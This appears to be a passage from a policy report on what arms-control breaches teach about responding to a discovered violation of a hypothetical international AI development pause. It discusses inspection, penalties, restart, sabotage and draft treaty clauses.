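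Good political relations helped bring about admissions of breaches. Shevardnadze admitted the radar was a violation when Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty, and Yeltsin admitted the biological programme existed when he wanted Western support. Yet the military laboratories stayed closed despite Yeltsin's goodwill, because the officials who had run the programme kept their posts. The ABM Treaty also survived bad relations. Podvig remarks that US-Soviet relations were already so poor in 1983 that the mutual accusations could hardly make them worse.

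The number of parties may matter as well. The biological, chemical and nuclear non-proliferation treaties, which have many parties, are all in force, while the three treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended. A country that leaves a large treaty because one member cheated also gives up its claim to the other members' compliance. But the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe also had many parties, and it effectively collapsed in 2023, when Russia withdrew and the United States suspended its obligations.

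Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as the United States or Russia was involved in most of them. The sample also leaves out every breach that nobody has discovered. Some of those may have lasted longer than the Soviet biological programme, so the typical delay before discovery is probably longer than these cases suggest. Baker's finding that the best inspection systems have had no known major failure has the same limit, because a system that missed a violation would also have no known failure. Including the missing cases would raise the survival rate, but only because nobody leaves a treaty over a breach they have not noticed.

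### The case for keeping a broken agreement

A government that discovers a breach may still be better off staying in the agreement, because it keeps its rights to information. After Iraq's breach of the NPT, the international community could strengthen an existing inspectorate that had staff, legal powers and years of experience. While Russia complied with New START, the United States received regular reports and could send inspectors to check them. Once the exchanges stopped, it had to rely on its own intelligence. This reason for staying doesn't apply to the Biological Weapons Convention, which never had inspections, and barely applies to the INF Treaty, whose regular inspections had ended in 2001.

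The agreement also gives everyone a standard for judging the violator. Without the ABM Treaty, the radar near Krasnoyarsk would have been an ordinary military installation. The treaty's rule on location was so clear that well-known American supporters of arms control joined the Reagan administration in calling the radar a violation. The biological weapons case is weaker support, but in 1992 Russia confirmed its commitment to the convention and reported what it had closed, and both would have been harder to ask for if the United States had left in 1984.

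Finally, other countries may continue to hold back after one country breaches an agreement. If Iraq's breach had ended the NPT, dozens of governments with reactors would no longer have been bound by their promise not to build bombs, or assured that their neighbours would not build them. Restraint can also continue between the two sides of a dispute. After Russia suspended New START, it said that it was still respecting the treaty's warhead limits, and the United States did respect them. The treaty may therefore have held down both arsenals for three years after it stopped providing information, though Washington could no longer check whether Russia was complying.

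### The case against

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control restrains only honest governments, because courts, Congress and the press make secret cheating difficult in the United States, whereas an authoritarian government can sign an agreement and ignore it. They expect China to ignore any AI treaty it signs. As historical evidence, they cite Soviet arms control and Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which the other powers knew about but did not punish.

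Of the seven cases, the INF Treaty best supports this view. From the late 2000s until 2019, Russia developed, tested and deployed a banned missile while the United States had no missiles of that kind. American leaders knew of the breach for about half of that time but stayed in the treaty, which prolonged the period in which only one side complied. Compliance with the biological convention was even more one-sided, and for longer, but that case is weaker evidence of harm because the United States did not want the weapons it was giving up.

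An agreement can also help a violator hide its breach. Soviet officials could answer every question about Sverdlovsk by pointing out that their country had banned biological weapons. In January 1990 the defence minister objected to sharing any information on the subject because it would contradict years of such statements. Russia's later annual declarations under the convention have consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. Because each false declaration makes a breach more embarrassing to admit, the agreement may even make a violator less willing to admit it.

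But Dodge and Hochberg's own examples do not quite support their conclusion. The powers that tolerated German rearmament lacked the will to respond, and they might have lacked it without a treaty too. The honest party is also not always helpless. During the radar dispute, the United States continued its missile-defence research, used START as leverage and got the radar demolished. The radar dispute differed from the INF case mostly because Moscow wanted something that Washington could withhold.

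Staying in therefore makes sense if the injured party would refrain from the banned activity even without the agreement, or if the agreement still produces information or pressure that could lead to a repair. If neither is true, each further year mainly benefits the violator. By that test, the United States was right to keep the biological convention and the ABM Treaty in the 1980s. The case for staying in the INF Treaty is less clear. Its compliance commission had failed by 2017, and staying in for several more years might have achieved nothing. But leaving also freed Russia to openly deploy as many of the previously banned missiles as it could afford.

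### What carries over to AI

In all four hidden cases, other governments went more than a year without proof, longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's main example. The radar was found soonest, when the Americans discovered it about three years into its construction. These delays were survivable because none of the breaches would have let the violator defeat the other side outright. The Soviet Union could not have used its anthrax against NATO without risking nuclear war. If an advanced AI model could disable an opponent's defences, B would have no such protection, and a similar delay could be fatal.

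The AI case is hardest to classify by how much the injured party values restraint. Under Gan's main payoffs, B would soon want to leave the pause after discovering a breach, which would make the pause similar to the INF Treaty. If B feared a race too much to restart one, the pause would be more like the biological convention. The agreement would survive and A would keep benefiting from it, so its survival would not show that it was protecting B.

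A limit on large clusters of chips has the same main advantage as the radar, because the building is visible and its location can itself be the violation. A ban on AI research is more like the biological convention, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of work that looks innocent, possibly at companies with a real civilian business, as some of Biopreparat's institutes had. Ford shares Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about limits on military AI.

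AI developers could also cheat in the ways states did. Iraq hid forbidden work beside declared work, and a developer could put an unmonitored hall beside a monitored one at the same data centre. Russia combined two kinds of permitted test, and a developer could similarly split a forbidden training run into jobs that each stay below the reporting threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to add up related jobs instead of judging each alone.

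Repairing a breach would probably be more like the biological case than the radar case, because demolishing the hall in the hillside would not erase hidden copies of the model or what the researchers had learned. A third country could also play the part that China played in the fate of the INF Treaty and New START. If the United States and China limited their own AI companies while a third country caught up, either might lose interest in the agreement even without a breach.

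Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record, which is that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. He recommends starting an AI agreement with a limited system whose inspectors already have the legal power to expand it. That power matters because reform after a failure is slow. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol, while the whole pause in Gan's example lasts only three years.

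## Responding to a discovered breach of an AI agreement

When B finds the hall in the hillside, A has so far lost only its secret. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this moment in January 1961, with a nuclear test ban in mind. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his main argument that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

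Iklé had several reasons to expect a weak reaction. The injured government may care more about its long-term plans than about answering a past breach, as when President Bush kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989. Public anger fades quickly, and the violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. A serious military response also requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", because the injured country must spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous competition.

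In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) distinguished measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement from measures that go further. He thought restoration alone was a poor deterrent, since a cheat that gets caught ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. With AI, a cheat may end up better off. If A cheats and B responds by resuming its own work, B's laboratories restart where they stopped, while A keeps what it learned during the breach.

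Forty years after Iklé described the problem, Roberts found that governments had far more tools for responding to violations, including permanent inspectorates and well-tested sanctions. But he found few cases in which these tools had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country. He still had some hope, because the worst violators of the time were Iraq and North Korea, and the major powers could unite against them. A pact between the United States and China would bring back Iklé's original problem, because the violator would be about as strong as the country trying to enforce the rules. The UN Security Council, the final arbiter for the large arms-control treaties, could do little, since both countries have a veto.

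### What A cannot give back

Suppose A's secret model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte. The model is then a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A spent months training it but can copy it in an afternoon. Even if inspectors watch A destroy a drive, they cannot establish that it held the only copy.

Running the model is only slightly harder to hide than storing it. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough for one copy. MIRI's draft requires only larger clusters to move into a monitored facility, so A could keep one copy running on hardware that nobody inspects. Running thousands of copies would take thousands of chips, so the parties can hope to limit how much A uses the model, but not to prove that A no longer has it.

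The methods are even harder to recover. If A's researchers learned to train three times as efficiently, their next project could match the first with 3,300 chips instead of 10,000, and satellites don't reliably recognise projects that small. A could also use the secret model's answers to train smaller, permitted models, which would gain some of its abilities.

B could demand that A share its methods so that neither side is ahead. That would restore the balance between them but not the safety margin. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* asks what would keep a deal stable once both governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. Each could run it without the other noticing, so the deal would depend on both fearing the result enough to hold back.

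Daley therefore argues that a system which finds a prohibited run only after A has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants records that can reveal a run while it is in progress, a rapid challenge process, and consequences that the parties have agreed on in advance.

### Four ways to respond

B's main options differ in how sure B has to be and in what happens if it is wrong.

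| Response | Proof B needs | Speed | Can B undo it? | Effect on the danger from AI | Can the agreement continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter inspection | Reasonable suspicion | Days, if A cooperates | Yes | Reduces it | Yes |
| Penalties, such as lost chips or market access | Enough to persuade whoever must impose them | Immediate for licensed chips, months for trade | Yes, unless chips are destroyed | Small, unless A loses many chips | Yes |
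| Resuming development | Near-certainty of a serious breach | Weeks to restart, months to catch up | No | Raises it | Only if the restart has a limit |
| Sabotage or force | Near-certainty, and the exact location | Hours to weeks, once prepared | No | Delays A's project but risks war | Doubtful between major powers |

Tighter inspection is the natural first step, because an honest A loses only some secrecy and B needs the information before it can choose any other response. Inspection is weak on its own, because A risks little by trying to breach the agreement if the worst it can expect is more inspectors.

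Penalties are more flexible. Daley mentions states suspending each other's access to markets, which hurts B too and takes months to have an effect. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a government that risks a breakout is probably adventurous. Taking chips has the advantage of reducing A's capacity for a second attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors will dismantle hidden capacity or bring it under monitoring once they find it, but this only takes away what A had no right to. A treaty could also make A give up, for example, ten declared chips for every hidden one. If A hid 10,000 chips, it would then lose another 100,000, and B could tell other states exactly what the penalty was for.

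The parties can arrange such measures in order of severity. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes responses ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. An agreed order helps B start early with a mild measure, but if B had to try every step in order, a breakout could succeed before B reached a measure strong enough to stop it.

### Whether to restart

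The best argument for resuming development is that B's threat to do so was supposed to deter A. If B does nothing, A keeps its lead, and other governments learn that they can cheat too. B would also be better prepared than when it stopped. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development by nearly two-thirds.

But a restart by B would also free A from the agreement. Suppose A has 10,000 chips in the hillside and five million in monitored data centres. Once the agreement collapses, A can openly use all of them, which gives it about 500 times as much computing as it had in secret. B could not reverse the decision either, because its own laboratories' discoveries would add to the knowledge that nobody can unlearn.

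A restart could also be more dangerous than the race the parties originally avoided. If chips accumulate during a pause, AI systems that can improve their successors may have vastly more computing power when it ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the importance of this effect depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If ordinary development was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster restart can add very little risk. If the risk was 10 per cent and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the accumulated chips could greatly increase it.

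Instead of waiting or racing, B could announce that it will train a model up to the level A has reached and then stop. This would deny A its advantage while leaving most of the agreement in place. The plan requires B to know what A's model can do and A to believe that B will stop. Matching A makes sense only if A's lead could be decisive. If B's defences can cope with A's model, matching it would add to the danger for little benefit.

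### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that once states understand what advanced AI means for their security, each will sabotage any rival project that threatens it. If every state expects this, none gains by rushing ahead, and the situation might become stable.

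By sabotaging A's project, B could respond to the breach without starting a dangerous programme of its own. If the project is secret, A may be unable to complain about a cyberattack without admitting what B attacked, so sabotage could stay out of public view in a way that sanctions cannot.

However, B cannot sabotage a project it has not found, so sabotage faces the same delays as every other response. If B finds the breach late, sabotage may also achieve little, since destroying the data hall does not affect copies of the model elsewhere. And an attack may lead A to hide its work better, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

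The danger of war is the more serious problem. Cyberattacks may not be able to reach a data centre under a hillside if A keeps it off outside networks, and bombing it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. A's leaders would have to judge within hours whether the attack was limited to AI. If the data centre also served A's intelligence agencies or armed forces, they might reasonably conclude that the attack went further. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that making both sides' computing vulnerable does not necessarily make their relationship stable. In a crisis, each side might want to strike before it lost the ability to.

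Sabotage probably deters best when B can do it early, cheaply and without killing anyone. B can meet these conditions against a slow covert project that depends on unusual equipment, but not against a finished model.

### The MIRI draft, from suspicion to exit

MIRI's draft treaty contains the most detailed procedure for responding to a breach. The treaty exists in two versions, a paper by Scher and colleagues and a text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The versions give their technical bodies different names.

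Under *Article X* of the online draft from If Anyone Builds It, a member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection, which a majority of the Executive Council must approve. The accused state must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches might catch a truck full of chips, but the accused state could still send an AI model out over a cable. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the draft calls for lists of acceptable people to be drawn up in advance.

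A majority vote would improve on unanimity only if the Council had more members than its two founders. With two members, a majority means both, so A could veto an inspection of its own hillside. The founders could solve this by excluding the accused from the vote or by giving each founder a yearly quota of inspections that need no approval.

Article X also forbids deliberate concealment that obstructs monitoring by other states. If A designed the hall to be hidden from satellites, it broke the treaty before it turned on any chips. B could act on that violation without knowing anything about the training run.

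A government can also demand an explanation, which the accused must provide within five days. That is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that even five days may be too long for AI. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can recommend remedies, including sanctions, and refer the dispute to the United Nations. An explanation and an inspection could take under two weeks in total, compared with the three months' notice the Vienna Convention normally requires. The recommendations are a weaker part of the design because someone still has to carry them out against a superpower.

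Article XII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* allows the most drastic responses. A member state may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacks must end when inspectors certify that the work has ceased, when the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

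No vote is needed before an action, and the Council reviews each one afterwards. This is the only practical order in an emergency, but it leaves the first judgement to the attacker. The trigger is also narrower than it looks, because it depends on intention. A could admit to training a prohibited model but deny that it was aiming at superintelligence, and B would have to prove the intention as well as the training run.

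Under Article XII, the parties would also promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocative or retaliate against them. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state relying on this promise or keeping it. The attacker would decide what counts as "measured" and "credible". The promise also matters only after A has broken the treaty's central rule, so B would be trusting a proven violator to keep a less important rule while B attacks it. The draft bases the right to act early on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one.

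If A's leaders wanted to avoid a war, the clause would still give them a respectable reason not to hit back. It would also make it harder for A's allies to join in. These effects are more likely when the target is a small country or a rogue company than when it is China or the United States. The two founders might sign the clause expecting to use it against others.

*Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice. The state must also hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under inspectors' supervision. Even then, other members may take protective actions against it. These terms stop a country from leaving in order to race, but they also apply to a country that leaves because another member cheated. That country would have to give up its chips while the cheater might still have some hidden.

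This follows from MIRI's view that any race to superintelligence would probably end in extinction. If that is right, B's restart would not remedy A's breach, and the treaty has to stop A instead. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed it to bomb a country that cheated but not to catch up with that country.

### How Plan A deals with cheating

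Plan A relies more on where the chips are than on procedure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants progress made under the deal to be reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his two ways to do this. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or the new data centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its homeland.

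In Forethought's account, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China discovered a violation, it could disable the chips by withholding the messages. Plan A's supporters call this mutually assured compute destruction, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats it as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The arrangement also deals with the problem of accumulated chips, because the new chips would not survive to be used in a race.

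The threat suits an open breakout, in which A expels the inspectors and turns its monitored data centres to forbidden work, better than it suits a covert breach. In Plan A's scenario, AI becomes able to do most office work, and the government pays citizens a dividend tied to the supply of computing. Destroying that supply because of 10,000 hidden chips would be so disproportionate that A might not believe B would do it. It would also leave the hidden chips intact. If the destruction covered only new chips, B would still be in a strong position, because each country's older declared stock would be far larger than any covert one.

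Friedman criticizes Plan A for treating the host countries as merely convenient locations. Canada and Mongolia would bargain over what they hosted, and might object to someone destroying it.

The AI Futures Project is less worried than Gan about a covert project. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports the Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's window is much shorter because the follower in his scenario uses its full research capacity and only has to reach the leader's frozen level. Whether B has months or years therefore depends largely on how many chips are hidden.

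The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds in its scenario below 10 per cent, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader objects that China might see slowing America as a victory in itself. A project can also fail because it is too slow, yet remain undetected. The cheating state then loses little, so a 10 per cent chance of dominating the century might look attractive. Low odds of success are enough to rule out cheating only if discovery is likely and brings a real penalty, as Iklé argued. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

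### A project found after 18 months

Suppose A's hall holds 10,000 H100s and has been running since month 3 of the pause. In month 21, a technician from the hall brings B the building's floor plans and chip serial numbers. B already has satellite pictures of the hall's oversized substation.

B asks for an explanation the next day. On day 6, A replies that the hall is used for weather forecasting. The Council approves an inspection on day 9, with A excluded from the vote, and inspectors enter on day 10. The serial numbers match, and none of the chips appear in A's declaration. Failing to declare them is itself a breach, so B can act before anyone has analysed the training records.

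B now suspends part of the agreement for 90 days. It stops approving A's permitted training runs and withdraws from joint safety research. It switches on its idle chips and brings back research teams, but stays below the training ceiling. Inspections and the incident channel continue. These steps prepare B for a restart without yet adding to the danger.

The next task is to estimate how close the hall has come to producing a decisive model. At 40 per cent efficiency, it has performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 200 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. As in the earlier example of a safety margin, suppose that a decisive model takes 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods known when the pause began. If A's team has tripled the efficiency of its methods each year, it now needs about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hall has done less than a tenth of the necessary work. A hall ten times the size would have been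 nearly finished, and no procedure that began on day 1 would have helped much.

To repair the breach, A moves the chips to a monitored site, surrenders others as a penalty and lets inspectors interview the staff. A also hands over the training records and a copy of the model. B should not ask A to delete everything immediately, because the model is the best evidence of how far A got. The two sides can seal the copy in a jointly guarded facility and test it there, though B will assume that another copy exists.

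Whether B should return to full compliance depends on what else A may be hiding. The next table shows how long a second project would take to train the decisive model.

| H100s that A might still be hiding | Using methods from the start of the pause | Using the methods A has now |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79 years | 15 years |
| 50,000 | 16 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 8 years | 18 months |
| 200,000 | 4 years | 9 months |
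| 500,000 | 19 months | 4 months |

B took 18 months to find the first hall. If finding another would take as long, and responding would take three more months, the agreement protects B only if a second project would need at least 21 months. B could have tolerated about 450,000 hidden chips under A's old methods, but it can now tolerate only about 87,000 because A's researchers have learned better ones, and inspectors cannot confiscate that knowledge. Further improvements in A's methods would lower the limit again.

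On day 100, the parties review the evidence. If factory and sales records leave no more than 30,000 of A's chips unaccounted for, B can resume full compliance in stages, starting with joint research and ending with switching its chips off again. If better inspections under the new arrangements cut the time to find a second hall to nine months, B could tolerate about 150,000 hidden chips.

If the records leave 200,000 chips unaccounted for, continuing the agreement no longer protects B, even if A has cooperated fully and regrets the breach. The same is true if A obstructs the count, because B then can't put an upper limit on the number of missing chips. In either case, the agreement fails Nitze's test of detecting a significant violation in time to respond. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from almost forty years of arms control that no other standard was workable.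 B then has reason to suspend the ceiling and begin a limited restart, while offering to stop if A accounts for its chips.

These numbers depend on an invented figure for the size of a decisive model, so they illustrate how B could reason, not what it should decide. A real government would have to use a range of estimates and would probably disagree with its own advisers about them.

### Clauses that help the parties return

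A snapback clause, like the one in the Iran deal, would make penalties automatic, so B could avoid a dispute over whether to penalise A. This is especially useful in a two-member Council, where A could otherwise block every penalty. In Iran's case, however, the returning sanctions did not restore compliance.

A party could invoke a snapback clause on weak evidence to gain an advantage. Snapback therefore suits penalties that the parties can reverse, such as suspending chip deliveries or permission for training runs. These penalties should expire unless an inspection confirms the breach. Snapback does not suit an automatic restart of frontier development, which the party could not undo if the alarm turned out to be false.

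The parties could also reduce the penalty for a government that reports its own breach. A government that cares only about the penalty should confess if the reduced penalty divided by the full penalty is less than its chance of being caught. With three independent layers of detection, B would find 77 per cent of hidden projects within three years, so a discount of more than 23 per cent might persuade A to confess. If one deception defeats the two stronger layers, the chance of detection is 27 per cent, and A would need a discount of more than 73 per cent.

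If confessing to a breach greatly reduced the sanctions, A could train in secret for a year, confess and keep the methods. Self-disclosure should therefore reduce only the sanctions, and A should still face the same inspections and lose the hidden chips. The offer would work best for breaches that A's leaders did not order. A government that discovers a rogue company's training run has little to gain by covering it up if prompt reporting spares it most of the blame. New leaders who inherit a covert project might also take the offer, though officials who ran it would try to stop them.

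The hardest question is who should judge evidence that B cannot publish. Iklé thought the evidence had to seem authoritative and impartial to the public. American accusations have often failed that test. Roberts recalls that many allies disbelieved the Reagan administration when it accused the Soviet Union of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a Sudanese medicine factory it had bombed was making weapons. But Roberts adds that allies sometimes find it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

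An expert panel with access to secret evidence could assess an accusation. Daley suggests a similar group for testing verification systems, one that both sides trust and that could keep the methods secret while publishing its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The panel's members would need to come from countries that both sides trusted, and the accuser's intelligence service would still worry about showing them its best source.

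B can often avoid the problem by using secret evidence only to choose where inspectors go. A spy's report doesn't have to convince the world if it leads only to a visit to the hillside, and everyone can use the evidence that inspectors find there. A low standard of proof is reasonable for the visit, because a mistake would only inconvenience A for a day and perhaps expose some of its secrets. Penalties, a restart or an attack should require evidence from the site. If A keeps the inspectors out, B still has not proved that a prohibited run took place, but everyone can see the refusal, and B can respond to that without exposing its source.
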